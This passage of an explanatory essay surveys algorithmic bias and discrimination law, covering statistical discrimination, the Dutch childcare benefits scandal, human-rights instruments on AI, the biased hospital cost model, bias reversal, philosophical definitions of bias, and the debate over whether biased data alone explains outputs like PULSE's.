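The benefits office might argue that the extra points for group B improve its predictions. In the example this is true. Suppose that, in both groups, overpaid claimants are four times as likely as others to miss an income report. The probability of an overpayment then follows from Bayes' rule, which combines a base rate with new evidence:

odds of overpayment after a missed report = odds in the group × 4

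For group A this gives odds of 10/90 × 4, or 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. For group B it gives odds of 20/80 × 4, or 1, which is a probability of 50%. If the office investigates claimants whose probability is above 40%, it will investigate everyone in group B who missed a report and nobody in group A. Half the people it investigates will have received the correct amount, and their conduct is no different from that of the group A claimants it leaves alone.

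This is statistical discrimination, the use of a true group average against an individual. Economists contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker dislikes the group. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, explains why the distinction matters for policy. Competition tends to weaken taste-based discrimination, because an employer who turns away good workers out of dislike loses them to rivals. Statistical discrimination can be profitable, so competition may not remove it, but better information about individuals can reduce it. If the office obtained a type of bank record that was 100 times as common among overpaid claimants as among others, the two probabilities would be 92% and 96%, and group membership would hardly matter.

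If the office ignored group membership, it would give everyone who missed a report the same probability of overpayment, 35%. For each overpayment it found, it would have to investigate almost two correctly paid people instead of one. According to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, American law permits some forms of statistical discrimination if the decision-maker proves that decisions made without the group information would be statistically worse.

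European courts have rejected that argument in race cases. In 2001 British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma passengers more closely than others, to stop people who intended to claim asylum. Roma passengers were much more likely to intend this. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2004 that the officers had discriminated directly on racial grounds. Lady Hale reasoned that the law entitles each person to be treated as an individual, whether or not most members of the group fit the generalization. Under this approach the economists' distinction makes little difference to liability, since an official who dislikes group B and one who merely relies on its average both treat a claimant worse because of ethnic origin.

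The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to age and sex in 2017. A Portuguese court had reduced the damages of a woman injured by medical negligence, partly because it thought that sex mattered less to a fifty-year-old mother of two. The European Court objected that the Portuguese court had relied on a general assumption without checking whether it was true of her. Nobody had shown this stereotype to be true even on average, but the objection would still apply if it were.

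Accuracy still matters when the complaint is indirect discrimination. If missed reports did not predict overpayments, using them would not serve the office's aim, and there would be nothing to weigh against the harm to group B. An accurate predictor does serve that aim, but the office must still show that the harm is proportionate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax administration pays in advance and checks afterwards. From 2013, its benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications an official should examine by hand. The model learned from past applications that the office had classified as correct or incorrect. Until 2018, its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

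Amnesty International described the system in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. Non-Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. Applications with high scores went to an official, who received no explanation for the score. Officials could stop the payments during an investigation. If they found a fault, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution to the childcare costs, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The administration also classified many parents as intentionally or grossly negligent, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

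The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of them on low incomes or from migrant families. Some lost their homes or jobs. Authorities placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care. However, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later compared these families with similar ones and found no indication that the scandal had made such placements more likely.

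The model was only one cause. Officials also opened many cases by investigating all the customers of a suspected childcare agency, and they reclaimed everything because of how the administration and the courts interpreted the law. Officials also used nationality outside the model. When they suspected 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals of fraud, they looked up all of the roughly 6,000 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

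The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement to the benefit depended on lawful residence, so the office did not need to know whether an applicant was a citizen. Using nationality directly disadvantaged non-citizens and could indirectly disadvantage ethnic minorities, who were more likely to lack Dutch citizenship. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Austria in 1996 for refusing a Turkish man an emergency payment because he was not Austrian, and said that only very weighty reasons could justify different treatment based solely on nationality. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the benefits office had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than other parents. As in *D.H.*, the figures created a presumption of discrimination, which the office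 then had to rebut.

The case also involved the right to privacy. The benefits office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in 2014, but in 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

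Amnesty International also alleged a breach of the right to an effective remedy. Parents could not learn why the office had selected them, and many could not obtain their complete files. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration, parliament and the courts had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. National bodies applying equal treatment and data protection law made the findings of discrimination and misuse of data. Amnesty's report is an advocacy organization's assessment rather than a court judgment.

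### Statements on machine learning

Campaigners applied these principles to machine learning before governments did. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights organization, launched the Toronto Declaration in May 2018. It adopts the Human Rights Committee's definition of discrimination and holds that a state remains bound by its obligations when it buys a system from a contractor. The Declaration calls on public authorities to assess the risks before they use a system, audit it regularly, and avoid systems whose decisions nobody can explain. It calls on companies to look for discriminatory effects during development and abandon projects whose risks are too high.

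In 2024 the Council of Europe, the organization of 46 states behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted the first international treaty on AI. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, and to provide remedies. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each party choose how to deal with risks from other companies. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and did not have enough by the end of 2025. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had signed it by then, but a signature alone does not commit them to carry out its terms.

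The Council of Europe has also addressed the difficulty of proving discrimination. In *D.H.* the applicants could survey head teachers, but someone whom a model has scored may not know that the model exists. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announces a step-by-step method for equality bodies, the public agencies that handle discrimination complaints. The method explains how to identify the system, gather information and assess it legally and technically. Equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal helped develop the project's tools.

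In the United Kingdom, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached similar conclusions about secrecy in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The report concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, the same three rights at stake in the Dutch case. One of its examples was the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee objected that developers can pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, even though those organizations are often less able to identify the risks.

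The committee called for an AI Bill and a single regulator. According to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the bill should ban some uses and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk. The committee also considers the mere presence of a human in the decision process an inadequate safeguard. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond. Privacy International gave evidence to the inquiry and supports new legislation.

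A United Nations special rapporteur's report examined the racially discriminatory effects of AI and made recommendations to states (United Nations, 2024). On 6 October 2026, the UN's 47-member Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (Institute for Ethics in AI), the law professor Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. The resolution names discrimination, including profiling, among the risks, reaffirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI, and calls on states to take appropriate measures against the harm. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

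These texts differ greatly in legal force:

| Text | Legal force | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights; convention on racial discrimination | Binding | States that have joined them |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Binding, with judgments by a court | The 46 Council of Europe states |
| *General comment No. 18* | Influential interpretation of a binding treaty | Nobody, by itself |
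| Toronto Declaration | Statement by campaign groups | Nobody |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | Binding once in force | States and organizations that ratify it |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights report | Recommendations | Nobody, though the UK government is expected to reply |
| Resolution 63/15 | Political commitment | Nobody, by itself |

None of them lets a rejected applicant sue a private company directly under international law. Companies' enforceable duties come from national legislation and, in the European Union, from laws such as the AI Act. *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Duha Ali describes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international guidelines on AI ethics as aspirational and unenforceable against a private company on their own terms. Ali looks instead to existing American laws on credit, housing and discrimination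 to secure part of what these texts set out.

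## How sample bias and discrimination are related

A skewed sample can lead to discrimination. Suppose the benefits office draws most of its old files by lottery, but in the eastern district its investigators have only checked claimants whom a neighbour reported. Nearly all of group B lives in that district, and hardly anyone from group A does. Of the reported claimants, 40% had been overpaid, although the true rate in the district is 20%. A model that uses only addresses will therefore give everyone in the east a risk of 40% and everyone else a risk of 10%. If the office investigates all claimants above 30%, it will investigate the whole district and nobody outside it. The rule refers only to addresses, but it puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage, and the office can't justify it because the 40% figure is wrong.

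People who complain about biased data usually have this kind of case in mind. It is one of four possible combinations:

| | Discrimination | No discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed sample | The office investigates a whole district because of files that began with neighbours' reports | The office draws 50 files from each group, so that it can estimate both overpayment rates well |
| Representative sample | A hospital's model predicts what patients will cost, and equally sick Black patients get less help | The office draws 100 files by lottery to estimate its total overpayments, and makes no decision about anyone |

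Drawing 50 files from each group over-represents group B but harms nobody, and reweighting recovers the overall rate. Medical researchers also skew samples on purpose. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for finding outcomes in health records that misrepresent one racial group, and reports a test of it on a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

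Cases with neither sample bias nor discrimination are easy to find, especially where the model isn't about people. Lindloff and Siegert mention a simple network that tells apples from cucumbers by shape and colour. Discrimination without a skewed sample is the combination that needs the most evidence.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial models to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such models score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically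 identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored below that but above the 55th percentile.

The model uses data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicts the cost of a patient's care in the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who compared the model's predictions only with costs would have found almost no racial disparity.

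Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The two comparisons differ because a patient's costs depend on the care they receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, as well as doctors' perceptions of Black patients and those patients' distrust of the health system. The hospital wanted to know who needed care. The cost figures recorded spending accurately but understated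 Black patients' need, which is an example of label bias.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A further experiment rules out the explanation that the commercial model, which its developer had trained on national data, simply didn't suit this hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two thirds of the hospital's own data and tested them on the remaining third, so the training sample and the test cases differed only by chance. Each model predicted a different outcome: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions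 that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of cases that each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

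Changing the predicted outcome from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, even though the researchers chose the sample in the same way. Collecting more records of the same kind would not have had this effect, because the model would only have predicted costs more precisely and reproduced the difference in spending more closely.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, but trained the model to predict an index that combined cost and health instead of future cost alone. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

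Doctors' judgement raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied applied a neutral rule that put Black patients at a disadvantage. This is indirect discrimination unless the rule has an adequate justification, though the researchers did not make a legal finding. The obvious justification is saving money, and they accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to reduce them. But their results weaken this defence. The programme saves money mainly by preventing medical crises, and a model that predicted chronic conditions captured almost as large a share of avoidable costs as the model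 that predicted total costs (18.2% against 18.7%).

### A true difference between groups

Label bias is still a statistical fault, so the hospital's model isn't a counterexample to Emory and Grossman's claim that all discriminatory bias is statistical. The benefits office is a harder test of that claim. Suppose it has corrected its sample by reweighting, and its investigators have recorded every outcome correctly. Group B's overpayment rate is still 20% and group A's is still 10%.

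Suppose also that the difference has an unjust cause. Employers have shut group B out of steady jobs, and people with irregular wages find it harder to report their income on time. Among correctly paid claimants, 10% of group A and 20% of group B have missed a report. Among overpaid claimants, the figures are 40% and 80%. The office can investigate everyone who missed a report, or it can choose the same number of people by lottery:

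| | Everyone who missed a report | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Overpayments found | 640 | about 200 |
| Correctly paid people investigated, group A | 720 (10%) | about 1,210 (17%) |
| Correctly paid people investigated, group B | 320 (20%) | about 270 (17%) |

The statistics in this table can't determine which policy is just. Choosing whom to investigate by missed reports finds three times as many overpayments and spares many people in group A. But it also doubles the risk of investigation for correctly paid people in group B, because of a disadvantage that employers imposed on them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much an investigation disrupts someone's life, and on how far a public office should avoid adding to an injustice it didn't cause.

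It also depends on what else the office could do. If it sent a reminder and an offer of help to everyone who missed a report, the predictions would stay the same but being flagged would do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about courts, which could send text messages about hearings or pay for transport and childcare, though researchers often assume that a judge can only release or detain a defendant. Mathematical definitions of fairness can show how a system's decisions differ between groups, but not whether any of the available decisions is acceptable.

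### When prejudice makes a model more lenient

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that under certain conditions, the more prejudiced the people who selected the training cases were against a group, the more favourably the model treats that group. They call this bias reversal. One would expect the model to share the prejudice of the people who selected the cases, which programmers call "bias in, bias out".

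Suppose the office's investigators telephone claimants before deciding whom to check. They notice that some claimants sound evasive, but nobody writes this down. In group B, 500 people sound evasive, and half of them were overpaid. Of the other 1,500, 10% were overpaid. In group A, 1,000 people sound evasive, and half of them were also overpaid. Of the other 7,000, about 4% were overpaid. The overall overpayment rates are still 20% for group B and 10% for group A.

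Even-handed investigators check everyone whose risk seems above 30%, which means the evasive claimants in both groups. Half of the checked files in each group show an overpayment. A developer who knows only each claimant's group and the results of the checks will fit a model that predicts a 50% risk for both groups. This is much too high, because the investigators checked only claimants who sounded evasive.

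Prejudiced investigators use a lower threshold for group B, say 5%, so they check all 2,000 of its members. They find 400 overpayments, a rate of 20%. The model now predicts a risk of 20% for group B and still predicts 50% for group A. It rates group B as lower risk, although members of group B are actually twice as likely to have an overpayment.

Rambachan and Roth write the investigators' rule as

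check a claimant if estimated risk ≥ c − τ

where c is the ordinary threshold and τ (tau) is the amount by which prejudice lowers it for the disfavoured group. As τ grows, the investigators rely less on the unrecorded clue for that group, and the checked files become more like the group as a whole. The predicted risk for that group therefore falls or stays the same, and the prediction for the other group doesn't change.

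Bias reversal has three main conditions. First, the outcome must be known only for the cases that people selected, and the model must learn from those cases alone. Second, those people must apply a different threshold to one group, for example because of dislike or a mistaken belief about the costs and benefits. Third, they must use informative clues that are missing from the data. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate, so the result doesn't cover police officers who plant evidence on members of one group.

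If the developer trains the model differently, it inherits the prejudice. The investigators in the example would produce these predictions for group B:

| What the model learns to predict | Even-handed investigators | Prejudiced investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment, from checked files only | 50% | 20% |
| The investigators' decision to check | 25% | 100% |
| Overpayment, counting everyone unchecked as correctly paid | 12.5% | 20% |

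Only the first row shows a reversal. According to Rambachan and Roth, developers of hiring software commonly train models to predict the human decision, and some medical models count missing outcomes as zero. The benefits office made the second mistake when it treated everyone it had never investigated as correctly paid.

In hiring, prejudice leads to fewer records from the disfavoured group, but the reversal can still occur. Managers who dislike a group hire only its most impressive applicants. These employees perform very well, so a model trained on employees' performance overestimates how well other applicants from the group would do. The managers' prejudice makes the sample less representative and the model more favourable to the people they dislike. In the telephone example, by contrast, prejudice made group B's files more representative.

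Rambachan and Roth checked their results with records of New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the records of Black and white pedestrians whom officers had searched, and used part of these to estimate each person's risk of carrying contraband, taking into account the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the remaining records, they simulated officers searching only people above a certain estimated risk, and varied how much lower that threshold was for Black pedestrians. They then trained new models without the stated reasons.

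As the simulated prejudice increased, models trained on the search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk. Models that predicted the decision to search, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more Black pedestrians there. Because the researchers created the differences in prejudice themselves, the test supports their account of the mechanism but can't show that any model police use is lenient to Black people.

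The result disproves the claim that a model trained on prejudiced decisions must inherit the prejudice, but it doesn't make prejudiced data a good way to achieve fairness. If the developer removes group membership from the inputs and the remaining data only partly reveal it, the gap between the groups can move in either direction. A model that is too lenient can also reduce a firm's profits. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that whether a firm does better with a model that reverses past prejudice or one that inherits it depends on how strong the prejudice was. When it was very strong, the firm does better with the model that inherits it.

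### Bias as departure from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard. This helps explain why sample bias and discrimination can occur separately. Sample bias deviates from a statistical standard, the make-up of the population, while discrimination deviates from a legal or moral one, and a system can meet either standard without meeting the other.

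Danks and London illustrate the difference with two professions. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Showing that either imbalance is a moral bias requires knowing how it arose and having a view about how a society should distribute such jobs.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object that this definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from a standard of performance, but nobody would call either biased. They prefer an idea from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). Kelly begins with a definition close to Danks and London's, but requires the deviation to be systematic. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*,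 he also distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", as in a biased referee, from a harmless one, as in a biased coin. He then observes that typical biases break some symmetry, such as a fair coin's equal chance of landing heads or tails, or a fair referee's equal treatment of both teams.

Waters and Honenberger define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". On their account, such a violation isn't bad in itself, but it might be bad for three main reasons: it can make a model inaccurate, lead to unfair treatment, or break a valid rule of reasoning. More than one reason may apply. If a model of consumers' preferences describes women badly because its sample contained too few of them, it is both inaccurate and unfair.

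Some philosophers doubt that "bias" has a harmless sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction between harmless and pejorative senses does not serve Kelly's purpose. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single definition to cover both prejudiced officials and biased coins. It matters less for technical terms such as "estimator bias", which statisticians can define as they like.

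Luck creates a problem for these definitions, because a biased method can produce an unbiased sample. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city that, unknown to the pollster, happens to match the whole United States perfectly. Conversely, the benefits office's fair lottery may by chance pick far too many overpaid claimants. Danks and London's definition doesn't specify whether the standard applies to the method or to the result. Kelly's requirement that the departure be systematic excludes the unlucky lottery, but it doesn't settle whether to judge the pollster's method or the answers it produced.

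Lindloff and Siegert propose a more difficult case, in which researchers survey every child in the world and use the results to design one curriculum for all of them. There is no sample bias, because nobody is missing. Every child has to learn the same things at the same speed, including a physically disabled boy in suburban Africa and a girl in a European city who is selectively mute, meaning that she can't speak in some situations. Lindloff and Siegert expect most people to call this model biased against children with disabilities, but they think the real problem is discrimination.

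Danks and London consider the curriculum unbiased by a statistical standard and biased by a moral one. The symmetry definition gives a less certain answer. The curriculum treats every child identically, so it breaks a symmetry only if the relevant symmetry is an equal chance to learn rather than equal lessons. The answer to the moral question therefore depends on which symmetry is "contextually relevant", and the definition doesn't explain how to decide that.

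The curriculum example is also a problem for Lindloff and Siegert's definition of discrimination as drawing distinctions along irrelevant lines, such as sex in hiring. The curriculum draws no distinctions, and its fault is that it ignores a relevant one. Human-rights law handles this case better, since the European Court of Human Rights recognizes that identical treatment can be discriminatory.

Danks and London's definition is the more useful of the two for comparing sample bias with discrimination, if Kelly's word "systematic" is added, because it requires people to name their standard. It can't be used to show that the standard is a good one, and people who disagree about justice will still disagree about whether a model is biased.

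### "Accurate, therefore unbiased"

Some people object that a model isn't biased if it accurately records an unequal world. They say that if group B really has twice the rate of overpayments, a model that predicts this is correct, and anyone who dislikes the result should complain to the employers who caused the difference. People have made a similar defence in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending.

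The objection is most convincing when the purpose of a model or dataset is to measure something. Waters and Honenberger point out that a perfectly symmetrical system would misrepresent a world that isn't symmetrical. Accurate records are also often the best evidence of an injustice. In the hospital study, for instance, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2. If someone had altered the medical records so that both groups looked equally healthy, Obermeyer and colleagues could not have discovered that the model was failing Black patients.

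The outcome a model predicts accurately may not be the one that matters. The hospital's model predicted costs accurately but not need, so its developer could not have defended it by citing its accuracy.

This doesn't answer the objection in the case of the benefits office, where the label is correct. The reply there has to be that the standard for bias can be moral as well as factual. Even perfect files on group B are biased relative to the ideal world that Ekstrand and colleagues describe, which has no illegitimate discrimination. A defender of the model can answer that anyone can check a prediction against the facts, whereas people disagree about what a just world would look like. That is true, but the office can't avoid the disagreement by keeping to the facts, because deciding to investigate group B more often involves a moral judgement that the difference in overpayments justifies the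 extra burden.

If the office decides that the burden is unjust, it can change the model or how it uses it. Danks and London defend changing the model in some cases. A model that distributes healthcare affects people's future health, so a developer might deliberately train it on data that show the desired distribution instead of the actual one. This would make the model statistically biased in order to meet a moral standard. Waters and Honenberger generally recommend keeping an accurate asymmetry in the model and preventing the asymmetry from affecting decisions unfairly.

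For the benefits office, the second approach is safer. If a developer altered the files to show a 10% overpayment rate in group B, the office would expect 200 overpayments there instead of 400. It would underestimate how much it had overpaid and how many people needed help with their reports. With accurate files, it can still choose to send reminders instead of investigators. The choice is harder when a score triggers a decision automatically, as the hospital's highest scores did, because the office would then have to change the score or the rule that uses it.

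The disagreement is partly about what "biased" means. Someone may reserve the word for factual errors, and call the accurate model unbiased but its use unjust. That definition is consistent, but it doesn't make using the model lawful. The House of Lords ruled that the immigration officers at Prague airport had discriminated against Roma passengers, even though the generalization they relied on was true on average.

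## Whether biased data is the whole cause

In June 2020, a Twitter user posted a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama beside the sharp face that a program called PULSE had made from it. The sharp face was a white man's. VentureBeat reported that PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. The researchers Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru then argued publicly about whether the training data were to blame.

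PULSE can't recover the original face, because many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so it generates a new one that fits. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which relies on StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic pictures of people who don't exist. PULSE starts from a random StyleGAN face and adjusts it in 100 small steps until a shrunken copy nearly matches the blurred input. StyleGAN's developers had trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr.

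### The exchange between LeCun and Gebru

LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's AI ethics team. In their exchange, which Andrey Kurenkov reproduces in The Gradient, LeCun began by writing, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because the photographs mainly showed white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred him to a tutorial she had given with a colleague. According to VentureBeat, she argued in it that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics.

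The next day LeCun replied that he had never said data were the only cause. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features a model uses, its architecture, its objective function (the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes), and the way people deploy it. But he maintained that data had become the main one. Developers used to design features by hand, which introduced their assumptions, whereas modern neural networks learn features from raw inputs such as pixels.

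Gebru declined to continue the discussion. Several researchers accused LeCun of lecturing an expert on her own subject and of telling her to be less emotional, while others thought he had been patient and polite. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025), LeCun emphasized that nobody can eliminate bias from an AI system.

LeCun and his critics agreed that bias can have several causes, but disagreed about how much the causes other than data matter. Experiments can help answer that question.

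### The evidence for blaming the data

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested LeCun's prediction about Senegal fairly directly in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. Paid annotators classed the people in 1,000 of the Flickr photographs as 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The researchers then trained a later version of StyleGAN on three samples of 12,000 photographs from another collection, in which Black people made up 80%, 50% or 20% of the faces and white people the rest. Each time, the generated faces had the same racial mix as the training sample, within the margin of error. One of the researchers, Devin Guillory, had criticized LeCun during the exchange.

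PULSE's developers also looked for other causes after the complaints. They changed which region of StyleGAN's possible faces the program searched, and restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to make a difference. The program found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, a variation they thought too small to be the main cause. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN itself, and cited an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white.

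*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared data with another possible source of bias, the programmers. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them students on an intensive course, each built a model to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical details on a job application. They applied their models to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers gave some engineers a training sample with realistic selection problems and others a sample without them. Two further groups got the flawed sample with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also got a short guide to correcting for selection.

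The flawed sample caused most of the bias in the 8.2 million predictions. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder.

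This is strong evidence that data mattered more than the programmers' identity or attitudes, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's other causes, because the researchers gave everyone the same outcome to predict and did not set out to compare objective functions.

Data may also be easier to correct than people. According to Stinson, LeCun shared a newspaper article in 2019 that made this argument. In the hospital study, researchers reduced the disparity far more by changing the predicted outcome than doctors did by using their judgement.

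### The slogan that algorithms cannot be biased

Some defenders of the data-only view argue from logic instead of experiments, saying that algorithms are mathematics and mathematics has no prejudices. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that learning algorithms can't be racist or sexist "any more than the formula y = ax + b can" (quoted in Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, *The Technology of Outrage*, 2024).

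Bridewell and colleagues point out that many AI researchers also believe that the human mind is an algorithm. If the mind is an algorithm, and algorithms can't be biased, then people can't be biased, which is absurd. They suggest the narrower claim that a general learning algorithm has no societal bias before it is given any data. This is more plausible, but it doesn't apply to the finished model, which has been trained on data.

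Stinson replies that whether the slogan is true depends on what "algorithm" means. It is obviously true of pure mathematics and obviously false of a whole system in use, so the interesting case is a set of rules for a particular task. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The boards' lists of names were presumably correct, and Stinson points out that fixing the dataset would mean making people change their surnames.

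### How an objective can enlarge a skew

A model amplifies a skew when its outputs are more lopsided than its training sample. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explain how this can happen in a system like PULSE, using cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the training images show dogs, and a blurred picture is twice as likely to arise from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule,

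odds of a dog = 80/20 × 1/2 = 2

so the picture shows a dog with probability 2/3. A program designed to be right as often as possible will return a dog. If no blurred picture favours cats by more than two to one, the program will return a dog every time, and the 20% of cats will vanish from its output.

Jalal and colleagues compared PULSE with posterior sampling, which picks an answer at random in proportion to its probability. For the picture above, posterior sampling would return a dog two-thirds of the time and a cat one-third of the time. Both methods used generators trained on the same images, and the mix of animals in the test matched the mix in training. The table gives the number of animals each method turned into the other species, starting from 8 × 8 pixel images.

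| Training images | Animals tested | Errors by PULSE | Errors by posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | 125 cats | 101 | 70 |
| 20% cats | 500 dogs | 10 | 59 |
| 80% cats | 500 cats | 1 | 71 |
| 80% cats | 125 dogs | 123 | 94 |

In the animal experiment, the data determined which species had more errors, and the method determined how many more. Whether the search matters is also disputed for PULSE itself. Its developers had found that restarting the search from different random places had no effect, but The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reports that the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces this way, using StyleGAN and the same Obama picture. As Klingemann himself said, a few faces can't settle the matter. The animal experiment is better evidence that the search matters, because it counted errors on hundreds of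 images.

However, posterior sampling still has a higher error rate on rare groups. In the first pair of rows, it made similar numbers of errors on cats and dogs, but it got 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs. To equalize the error rates for two groups, Jalal and colleagues correct the data by reweighting the training distribution so that each group has the same total weight.

Developers can also amplify a skew after training. Image generators often use truncation, which pulls each random starting point towards the average so that the picture looks more typical. Annotators in the study by Maluleke and colleagues judged truncated images to be better quality. But at the strongest setting they assessed, the share of Black faces from the generator trained on the Flickr photographs fell from 4% to 0%. Truncation removes whatever is unusual in the sample, regardless of race, so it favoured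 Black faces when the generator was trained on 80% Black faces.

### Errors that correct data would not prevent

An objective can disadvantage a small group even if the data are complete and accurate. Stinson's example is k-means, a standard method for dividing points into a chosen number of clusters. It places the cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre.

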